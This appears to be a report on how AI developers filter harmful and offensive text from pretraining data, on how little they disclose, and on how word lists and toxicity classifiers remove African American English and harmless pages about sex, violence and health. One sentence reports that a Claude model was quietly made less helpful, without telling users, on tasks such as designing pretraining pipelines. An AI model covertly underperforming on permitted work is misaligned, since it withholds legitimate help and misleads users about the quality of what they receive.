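| Olmo 3 (2025) | Blocklist of adult sites | Kept, unless the address is on the list or a quality filter removes it |
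| Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 (2026) | "deduplication and classification" | Unpredictable |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra (2026) | "safety filtering" | Unpredictable |
| Reflection AI on Beam (2026) | NSFW content | Probably kept, depending on what NSFW covers |

None of the short descriptions in the table has the definition, examples and exceptions that make Meta's policy usable. They also name no owner beyond the company. Comparing thresholds is less fair, because Meta doesn't publish the scores at which its classifiers remove a post either. Dolma's developers are ahead of the platforms on this point, because their settings are in their code.

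Labs do keep dates and change logs for things other than filters. Google's list of model cards gives a date for each, and OpenAI keeps a log of changes to its GPT-6 Astra system card. On 22 September 2026, for instance, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test after finding that it had run the test with the wrong settings. A filter could have the same kind of log, with a one-line entry recording, for example, that a developer had taken "sex" off its word list.

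### When the written rule is the filter

A language model can do the labelling that platforms used to give to human annotators. The developer writes a rubric, which is a set of categories with descriptions and examples, and puts it in a prompt with a web page. The model assigns the page to a category, and the developer removes pages in the bad categories. The written rule is therefore nearly the same text as the prompt used to filter.

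*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) includes a rubric of this kind. It uses three labels because the usual two, safe and toxic, lump an article about preventing suicide together with a page that encourages it. *Safe* pages have nothing to do with any listed harm. *Topical* pages discuss a harm neutrally or for education, and developers should keep them. *Toxic* pages promote or contain the harm itself. The rubric applies these labels to five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

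The clinic's page is an easy case here because "clinical sexual health resources" are the first item under topical sexual content, which also covers artistic nudity and education about consent. The toxic column lists graphic exploitation, the normalisation of non-consensual acts, and commercialised underage content.

Read literally, that column leaves out ordinary pornography made by consenting adults. But the example web address belongs to a general pornography site, so the researchers presumably meant to include such material. Facebook's reviewers would have recognised the problem. Examples often show part of a rule that its wording leaves out, which is a good reason to publish both.

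To test the rubric, the researchers first ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million pages from Common Crawl. It picked out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. They built a test set of 491 pages by sampling from these across all the topics and adding some unrelated pages. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience in judging such content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The specialists then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

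The researchers gave the full prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its toxic labels with the specialists':

| Area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The result for sexual content is good. The test set had 41 toxic and 40 topical pages, so these rates correspond to catching about 36 of the toxic ones and wrongly flagging about four others. The clinic's page would very likely be kept. A page about recovering from an eating disorder would be at more risk of removal, because about four in ten of the pages labelled toxic for self-harm were wrongly labelled. That figure is uncertain, though, because the test set had only 12 truly toxic pages in that area.

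Much of the trouble with hate and violence came from "reporting pages", the researchers' term for pages that relay someone's hateful statement without endorsing it. Moderators have struggled with such cases for years, and a clearly written rubric hasn't solved the problem.

All of these figures may somewhat overstate performance. The researchers refined the prompt step by step against this test set, although they also mention a separate development set. Precision would probably also be lower on an ordinary crawl, where toxic pages are much rarer than in the test set.

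Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4o and expected it to do worse on other models. When they ran the identical prompt on Google's Gemini 2 Flash, recall fell from 0.79 to 0.55. It was 0.23 with Gemma 2 and 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1, which means the R1 filter let through nearly everything it was written to catch. The Perspective classifier, which uses no rubric, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so a rubric in the wrong model can be worse than an off-the-shelf toxicity score.

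What a filter removes therefore depends on both the written rule and how the model applies it, much as the effect of "Feel bad? Take it down" depended on who was applying it. If a developer publishes a rubric without naming the exact model, the rubric is less predictive of what the filter removes than it looks. Newer models may well follow rubrics more uniformly than these did, but developers can measure this and shouldn't assume it.

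Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used the prompt to label three million pages and trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 of them. Measured against the prompt's labels, which themselves contain errors, HarmFormer's precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81, but its recall for hate and violence was only 0.44. Because HarmFormer imitates the larger model's application of the rubric, the written rubric predicts its decisions less well than it predicts the larger model's.

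Reflection AI built its quality filter for Beam in much the same way. It had a language model with a handwritten prompt label several hundred thousand documents, then trained a small classifier on the labels. On a small hand-labelled test set, the language model's judgements agreed with people's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The score measures agreement about quality, not harm. Still, the example shows that a company training a large commercial model can afford the method and is willing to publish an agreement score.

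### Reasons for saying little

EleutherAI says companies reveal so little about pretraining because details could help competitors or help copyright holders sue.

Competition matters for data in general. Selecting text well makes training cheaper. By Reflection AI's measurements, a developer using a well-known open quality classifier would need about 35% more computing power to match the results of the company's own classifier. Anthropic seems to regard this kind of expertise as sensitive in itself. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first made Claude Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help with tasks such as designing pretraining pipelines. Anthropic has since modified that restriction.

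But competition doesn't explain well why labs say so little about how they filter harmful text. Reflection AI described how it built its valuable quality classifier but didn't define NSFW, even though a rival could hardly use that definition to build a better product. If the company had been guarding trade secrets, it would have published the definition and withheld the details of the classifier.

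Another possible explanation is that labs have little filtering to describe. Stranisci and Hardmeier argue that developers lost interest in filtering for harm and turned to post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model how to behave. Beam fits this account. Its developers devote several pages to safety post-training and report that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. They measured how often the model wrongly refuses requests, but apparently put much less effort into measuring how often text was wrongly removed.

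The copyright argument is stronger, but it mainly concerns which sources a developer used. A rubric like that of Mendu and colleagues describes kinds of text and doesn't reveal whether the developer copied a particular newspaper. Error rates are riskier to publish than definitions. A recall of 79% means that about a fifth of the toxic pages stayed in, which a plaintiff or a hostile journalist could use against the developer. A lawyer might understandably advise keeping the error rates private, but that wouldn't justify keeping the definitions private too.

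Platforms also have reason to keep their rules secret because users can evade a rule once they know it. Someone who learns that a filter looks for a particular slur can swap a letter for a digit and see within minutes whether the post stays up. The owner of a web page gets no such feedback and usually has no interest in being in a training dataset. Spammers and people who deliberately plant text for models to learn from do have an interest, but they would want to know about the spam and quality filters, which open developers already describe in most detail.

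Labs have a better reason to keep a filtering rule secret when publishing it could be dangerous. EleutherAI published a fairly full account of its biology filter, reporting that the blocklist has about 6,000 terms, that two matches send a document to a classifier, and that the blocklist alone would remove about 10% of the data. It says it could be this open because the knowledge it filtered was only a proxy for truly hazardous knowledge. A working list of terms that mark hazardous research might help someone find that research, whereas publishing a rule about sexual health poses no comparable danger.

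The main argument for publication is that it has already helped researchers find a filter's mistakes. Dodge and colleagues could examine what C4's word list removed because Google's researchers had made the list and the unfiltered data available. If a company uses the same list today without disclosing it, the filter makes the same mistakes, but nobody outside the company can point them out.

Publishing a rule also takes little work. The categories of Mendu and colleagues fit into one table, and a developer that filters with a rubric already has the text. It would need to add the name and version of the model that applies the rubric and, if its lawyers allow, how closely the model's labels match human labels in each category. A change log would have to cover the model as well as the wording, because switching models can change what the filter removes even when the wording stays the same.

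## Do filters remove dialects as hate speech classifiers did?

In 2019, two groups of researchers reported that programs trained to recognise abusive tweets flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) much more often than other tweets. AAE has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and everyday phrases that sound rude to many outsiders. To its speakers, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, put both sentences into Perspective, the comment-scoring service that some developers now use to filter training data. The standard version scored 6% for toxicity and the AAE version 95%.

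### What the two groups found

Most Twitter users don't state their race or dialect, so both research groups relied on a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. Blodgett's team collected tens of millions of tweets tagged with a location in the United States and looked up the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in the census. They trained a statistical model to identify words typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The detector estimates how much of a text's language matches each group's. Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if the estimate for the Black group is at least 80%.

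The detector looks only at words, so some of its guesses are strange. In examples from *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), "I did not mean to say dat" gets 96% for AAE, which seems reasonable, but "Smh", a common internet abbreviation of "shaking my head", gets 90%.

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two collections of tweets that other researchers often used for this purpose. Crowdworkers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the first collection into hate speech, offensive and neither, and about 100,000 in the second into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English (AAE) and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned ones.

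A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The first classifier matched the crowdworkers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Its accuracy on AAE was that high only because the crowdworkers had labeled at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test set offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually agree with the labels.

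The team also checked the result without the dialect detector by running the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This gap was smaller than the gap between dialects, probably because many African Americans tweet mostly in mainstream English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested a wider range of training data. They trained simple word-counting classifiers on five collections and ran them on random samples of tweets by users whose language the detector strongly matched to one group.

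| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 tweets, labelled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| About 7,000 tweets, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| About 25,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| About 20,000 tweets, labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
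| About 92,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The widest gap came from a dataset that Davidson had helped create. Labels from anti-racist and feminist activists also produced a gap, so expertise in discrimination didn't prevent it.

These percentages don't prove bias on their own, since the two sets of tweets might have contained different amounts of abuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained the same rude word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in -a, one classifier labeled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with "bitch", another classifier labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Differences in vocabulary explain part of the original result, and Davidson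 and colleagues concede that without human labels for the tweets they can't rule out real differences in abuse. Sap and colleagues had such labels when they counted false positives, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

### How a dialect becomes a warning sign

The problem starts when researchers collect the tweets. Because abuse is rare on Twitter, they search for it with lists of hateful terms. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returns many AAE tweets, most of which contain words that outsiders consider rude.

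Crowdworkers then label each tweet without seeing who wrote it or what it replied to. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may take "his ass" as an insult. Nearly half of the workers who labelled the largest collection were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all understood English well enough for the task.

Finally, the classifier learns which words go with which labels. If workers called 80 out of 100 tweets with a certain word offensive, that word will raise the score of any new tweet, whoever wrote it. Sap and colleagues looked at the weight a simple classifier gave each word. In the larger collection, the two words that counted most towards "hateful" were forms of the n-word that are strongly associated with AAE and often harmless within it.

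The team also tested the labelling step by giving 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, another was told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, crowdworkers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

Part of this effect must come from the instructions. The two informed groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and they saw examples of harmless AAE. The experiment therefore shows that a context label and a written rule work together, but not how much each contributes. This matters little to people writing labelling guidelines, since they can supply both.

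Toxicity ratings also vary with the labellers' own views. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale.

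If the labels are biased, the false positive rates above are probably too low. When a crowdworker wrongly labels a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier does the same, the classifier's answer counts as correct.

### Attempts to repair the classifiers

Researchers first tried changing the training method without changing the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposed adversarial training, in which the classifier learns to detect abuse while a second objective discourages it from relying on signs of AAE. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues described the resulting gains in fairness as small and tested several other methods.

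One method trains a helper model using only the dialect as input, to make the main classifier less likely to rely on dialect as a shortcut. Another trains the classifier only on the examples that are hardest for it to classify, because it can often label the easy ones correctly just by detecting a swear word.

They also tried correcting the labels. For each AAE tweet that crowdworkers had called toxic, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite it in white-aligned English. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to match. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

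| Classifier | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With the dialect helper | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting about one in nine of the labels on AAE tweets labelled toxic worked better than any change to the training method. The classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets about 1.5 times as often as white authors' tweets, down from 1.7 times. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is error.

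Zhou and colleagues warn against using their method in practice. One reason is that GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE, because of how OpenAI selected it. A model trained on little AAE is poorly suited to correcting people's misreadings of it.

### From comment sections to training data

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Its early training data consisted of Wikipedia discussion-page comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Jigsaw opened the free service in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment sections of The New York Times.

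Language model developers also began to use Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 in which the researchers used it to filter training data. It names Google and DeepMind among the companies that reported doing this. The record for individual models can be unclear. For example, accounts differ on whether DeepMind filtered the data for Gopher, a language model it described in 2021, with Perspective or with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit search results.

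Jigsaw's labels also affected training data that was not filtered with Perspective. The company published large sets of labelled comments and ran public competitions with them, so anyone could train their own classifier. The toxicity classifier for Dolma, the Allen Institute's open dataset, was trained on Jigsaw's data.

Perspective was built for short comments and is not well suited to filtering web pages. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. A developer who submitted whole pages could therefore drop one that opened with a quoted insult and keep one with abuse further down. The scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw adjusted them on a set of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four in five web pages with that score are toxic.

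Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, which was sensible because slurs and coded language change. But it didn't number the versions or keep a public log, and its mailing group didn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a widely used set of test prompts and found that about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 had gone the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the drop in toxic prompts at 49%.

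A developer who filtered with the same threshold before and after such an update would have removed quite different pages. The scores at the start of this section are from 2019 or earlier, so they may not describe how Perspective treats AAE now, because an update could have narrowed or widened the gap. Changes to Meta's hate speech policy are easier to track, since critics can look up when the company changed a sentence.

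Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun a filter that used it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the labelling guidelines. Without the guidelines and some information about the labellers, outsiders can measure how Perspective treats a dialect but can't find out why.

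Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after the closure. Detoxify, the open alternative that researchers use most, was trained on the same competition data. Ghimire tested a related open classifier, also trained on Jigsaw's comments, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire assumed all the tweets were harmless without checking them, so some of the difference could reflect real toxicity. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, which suggests a minority of tweets with very high scores produced most of the difference.

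Newer tools avoid some of these problems. An open model such as Llama Guard takes its definition of harm from a prompt, like the rubric of Mendu and colleagues, and users can keep a copy of the model so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. But few people track versions of their prompts either. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools.

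### What C4's word list removed

The most direct evidence about training data comes from Dodge and colleagues, who ran Blodgett's detector over C4 with and without its word-list filter. They assigned each page to the variety of English with the highest estimate. The filter used a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of search suggestions. It removed 42% of AAE pages, 32% of Hispanic-aligned pages and 6.2% of white-aligned pages.

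Of the remaining pages, 97.8% were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

Four years later, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same detector in *Data Caricatures*. They found 447,032 AAE pages in C4 before the word-list filter and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%. The filter removed only about 8% of all pages. Their count differs slightly from the earlier one, but in both, the filter removed AAE pages at several times the overall rate.

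The filter also changed the mix of AAE features in the data. Before filtering, the most common feature was leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", but this became much rarer afterwards. AAE varies by region and class, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the filter affects some groups of speakers more than others.

These figures are removal rates, and some of the removed AAE pages must have been pornographic or abusive. Neither team measured how many, so the figures are only loosely comparable to the false positives that Sap and colleagues found. Still, real abuse could explain the whole gap between 42% and 6% only if it were far more common in the AAE pages, and the list is known to match harmless words.

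### Were the pages really in AAE?

Blodgett's detector was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read 1,054 texts, mostly from C4, that the detector had matched with AAE.

| Detector's estimate for AAE | Texts in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 44.7% |
| 60% to 70% | 36.3% |
| 70% to 80% | 36.7% |
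| 80% to 90% | 30.9% |
| Above 90% | 23.0% |

More than half of the texts had no features of AAE, and the detector was least accurate where it was most confident. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A page that consists almost entirely of rappers' names lacks the common words that lower the estimate when a real person writes in AAE.

The readers saw only texts with estimates above 50%. Those texts make up about a fifth of the C4 pages that the detector assigned to AAE, so its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

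Even the texts with real AAE features were often poor examples of the dialect. The readers judged that 51% of them probably weren't by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author. Others were by companies imitating AAE on social media, such as one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the AAE pages in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with published hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because their search missed lyrics with different spellings. But an ordinary phrase of eight tokens could also match by chance.

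The 42% figure is hard to interpret because it covers a mixture of AAE, lyrics, imitations and spam. If the word list had mainly removed the spam, the finding about dialect would not hold.

The readers found AAE more often among the texts that the list had removed than among those it had kept. If that pattern holds across C4, the list removed real AAE at a higher rate than the detector's figures show. This suggests that the gap is not just the product of a bad detector, though the evidence is weak because only about a quarter of the texts they read had been removed.

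The readers also judged whether each AAE text would be appropriate for a language model to write and whether it reinforced a stereotype. They rated the removed texts worse on both questions, but their agreement was slight on the first and no better than chance on the second. Since three readers who shared a dialect and a professional background couldn't agree on what was stereotypical, one developer is unlikely to settle the question by choosing a threshold.

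### Sixteen newer filters

Many developers have since moved from word lists to classifiers and language models. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared the filters' average scores on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection. Thirteen of the 16 scored the AAE pages lower, which would make those pages more likely to be removed. Dolma's toxicity classifier was one of the thirteen, even though its developers had checked it on several English dialects.

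Two of the three exceptions were quality filters trained to favor text resembling Wikipedia. This is surprising because Wikipedia's English is formal. One possible explanation is that Wikipedia has many articles about rappers, so the filters give high scores to pages full of rappers' names.

That explanation points to a serious weakness in the test. The researchers used only pages where the detector's estimate was at least 80%. In C4, those were the pages where readers found AAE least often, in at most 31% of texts. Some of the thirteen filters may have been right to give spam a low score. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect a quality score in any dialect.

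The test also compared average scores rather than counting removals. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured a removal rate of one mention in a thousand. Even if Perspective removed AAE at ten times that rate, a developer would lose only about 1% of the text in that dialect.

Quality filters can do more damage because they discard so much more text. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The articles were all student journalism, so spam can't explain the result. The study concerned class and place more than dialect, but it shows that a filter can favor some groups' writing even when it isn't built to detect offensive text.

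The shares of AAE in open datasets also suggest that quality filters matter more than toxicity filters.

| Dataset | Documents that the detector assigned to AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a version of FineWeb that keeps only pages a classifier considers educational. Its share of AAE is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, whereas C4's word list reduced the share by only about a third. Most lyrics and spam would fail a test of educational value in any dialect, so the drop doesn't prove the classifier penalises AAE. A fair test would compare pages on the same subject, such as two explanations of how to change a tyre, one in AAE and one in standard English.

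### Filters or sources?

Even before filtering with the word list, only about one C4 page in 900 counted as African American English, and many of those pages were mislabelled. The dialect would therefore have been almost as rare without the list. Deas and colleagues suggest that developers' choice of sources may matter more than their filters.

They tested this idea by running the 16 filters on AAE from tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven filters gave the transcripts the highest scores. Many filters thus score everyday spoken AAE fairly well, but the web has few such transcripts for them to keep. The experiment didn't include transcripts in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters would have scored those even higher.

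Other filters may also partly explain why AAE was rare before the word list was applied. C4's developers had already removed pages that a language identifier rated less than 99% likely to be English, and Blodgett and a colleague had shown that such programs are more likely to mistake AAE for another language. The developers also removed lines without closing punctuation, which would affect casual writing in every dialect. To separate the effects of sources and filters properly, researchers would have to follow the same AAE pages from the raw crawl through every step.

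It is also unclear how much AAE a dataset should contain. Deas and colleagues compare their figures with the US population, but many Black Americans write for the web mostly in mainstream English, and these studies count their pages as mainstream. A low share of AAE therefore doesn't show that a dataset leaves out Black authors. But a model trained on that dataset will have few examples of the dialect to learn from, and many of those will be song lyrics or advertisements.

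### Effects on finished models

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether making a model less toxic also makes it worse at AAE. They applied several detoxification techniques, prompted the models in different dialects, and had both programs and people judge the results. The techniques made the models less useful for AAE and for text that mentions minority groups. Xu and colleagues traced this to the same false associations in toxicity datasets that Sap and colleagues had described.

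Hartmann and colleagues cite this work when they argue that filtering with Perspective leaves models worse at understanding AAE. But the techniques that Xu and colleagues studied mostly adjust an existing model, so their results are only indirect evidence about pretraining filters. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind provided more direct evidence in 2021, when they trained models on text filtered with Perspective. Those models were worse at predicting text in minority dialects, though they also produced less toxic text.

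Both experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. Current models are trained on far more text and may learn AAE well even if it makes up a much smaller share of the data. Deas and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which newer models still made covertly racist judgements about people based on their dialect. This bias is a different problem from failing to understand AAE, and keeping more AAE in the data might not solve it, especially if much of the added text mocks the people who speak it.

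A developer could also miss the damage by grading the model's output with the same classifier that filtered its training data. If Perspective does both, a model that has learned to avoid AAE will get a better score. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular. Developers can easily avoid it by testing the model on harmless AAE that the filter played no part in selecting.

### Remedies with results behind them

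Improving the labels has the best record so far. Telling labellers about the dialect and giving them written guidance reduced the share of "offensive" answers for AAE tweets by about a quarter. Correcting existing labels reduced false positives by a similar proportion. Zhou and colleagues recommend hiring AAE speakers or experts as labellers, but they didn't test this. The activists' labels that Davidson and colleagues examined are a reason to measure the effect of hiring such labellers before relying on it.

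Dropping the word list is simpler, and would give C4 about 60% more pages that count as AAE, according to Deas and colleagues' counts. It would also let in more pages that AAE speakers themselves consider inappropriate, so a developer would probably want another filter in place of the list. A language model with a written rubric could tell a greeting from an insult more reliably than a list can, but Mendu and colleagues didn't report results by dialect when they tested their rubric.

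Adding better sources would improve the quality of the AAE in a dataset more than loosening any filter. Transcripts of real conversations are the obvious candidate, but Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from AAE speakers without their consent could put their privacy at risk. They also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. A developer can respect that preference and still train on AAE, because a model needs to understand users who write in AAE even if it always replies in mainstream English.

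## What happens to harmless text about sex, identity and violence?

Filters can also remove harmless text in standard English because of its subject. A court report on a hate crime, a leaflet about breast cancer and a memoir about coming out all share words with abuse or pornography.

Philosophers distinguish between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. A man who shouts a slur at a woman on a bus uses it. When she later writes "He called me a ..." on her blog, she mentions it, because she is reporting what he said. But some harmless text uses the offending word. A clinic that gives advice on safe sex uses "sex" in its ordinary meaning, and a lesbian who proudly calls herself a dyke uses a slur. Readers recognise such cases from the surrounding words, the author and the purpose of the page.

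A word list ignores all of this. C4's filter removes any page that contains a word on its list, regardless of word order, so "He called me a ..." and "You are a ..." produce the same match. Toxicity classifiers can do better, but they too can treat particular words as warning signs, as they did with African American English.

### Exceptions on platforms

Platforms had the same problem with pictures and videos, and responded by adding exceptions to their rules, often after a public embarrassment.

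The Egyptian video that Nicole Wong remembered taking down and restoring at YouTube in 2007 was probably one of Wael Abbas's. Abbas, a journalist and activist, uploaded recordings of protests, voting irregularities and police violence. One showed police officers raping a Cairo taxi driver with a nightstick. News programmes around the world broadcast it, and a court sent two policemen to prison. In November 2007 YouTube closed Abbas's account after complaints about violent content. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reports that 181 videos were lost, while Bayard's *YouTube Suspends Account of Prominent Egyptian Blogger and Anti-Torture Activist* (2007) gives Abbas's own estimate of nearly 100 items.

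YouTube restored the account within days. In a statement printed in Arab Media & Society's *YouTube Restores Egyptian Blogger’s Site*, the company said it had removed the videos because "the context was not apparent". Abbas could upload the video again if he added enough context for viewers to understand it. He believed that YouTube would not have restored the account without coverage by Reuters and CNN. According to Hot Air's *When should Google remove inflammatory videos from YouTube?* (2012), YouTube then began to allow violence in "educational" or "documentary" videos, which later helped activists in Tunisia, Syria and elsewhere publish evidence against their governments.

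This exception depends on the uploader to explain what a video shows. That is reasonable to ask of a journalist, but someone who films an air raid on a phone may upload the video with no description. The Syrian archivist Hadi Al Khatib claims, according to the Social Science Research Council, that YouTube has removed more than 200,000 videos of bombings by the Syrian government. The figure comes from a campaigner and doesn't show how many of the videos came with an explanation.

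Facebook's best-known case was its removal of Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland had posted it in August 2016 among pictures that had changed the history of war. The newspaper Aftenposten covered the dispute, and Facebook deleted the photograph from the paper's page too. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the picture after its editor published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and Facebook removed her post as well.

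Facebook's reviewers had applied the rule correctly, because the company banned pictures of naked children and this was one. Reuters reported that October that Facebook's trainers had even used the photograph as an example of what to remove. Facebook at first defended the decision by saying it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one case and not in others. The argument is a serious one, because a reviewer with a few seconds per post can recognise a naked child much more reliably than a historic photograph.

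Facebook gave way on 9 September. In October it said it would allow more posts that people find "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if they broke its rules. Dave Willner had tried to get rid of this kind of standard. Two reviewers can easily disagree about what is newsworthy, so the exception works best if a few senior people apply it to a few cases. It would have helped a prime minister more than an unknown user whose picture got no press coverage.

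A clear exception can also fail if software can't apply it. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. Facebook's nudity rules allowed nipples for this purpose, but an automated system removed the post. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of the company's decisions. The case was among the Board's first decisions, which *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* dates to 28 January 2021.

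Facebook restored the post after the Board chose the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway. It found that the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for breast cancer in the picture, and recommended better detection of text within images. It also pointed out that Instagram's short guidelines didn't state the exception clearly, so a user who read them could have concluded that the removal was correct.

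An exception therefore works only if the reviewer or program has access to the evidence it depends on, such as a caption or the words printed on a picture. This is easier with web pages than with videos, because much of a page's context is in its text. A pretraining filter could use that context if the developer chose a tool that reads more than single words.

### A word list for search suggestions

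The word list used to filter C4 comes from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that the company used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its staff chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures and languages, so the list was only their best guess. They invited anyone to add words.

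For search suggestions, this is a sensible way to choose words. If a site doesn't suggest "nude" when someone types "nu", a painter looking for life models can type two more letters and still find the pictures. But C4 drops a whole page from the training data if it contains the same word, so a wrong guess does much more damage.

Moderators can use the list more cautiously. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, includes it among resources that an app could use to restrict posts or flag them for human review. IFTAS also warns about unintended consequences. C4's developers had no reviewers to send pages to, so they deleted every page that matched.

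Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the pages that the list had removed from C4. They used a program to sort the pages into 50 clusters by the words they shared. Sixteen of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or baby care.

The other 69% of removals weren't necessarily mistakes. Some clusters consisted of hate speech, and Dodge and colleagues labelled whole clusters by their typical words instead of reading each page, so a page of abuse could have ended up among the political pages, and good sex education among the sexual ones. But the list was evidently poor at detecting pornography.

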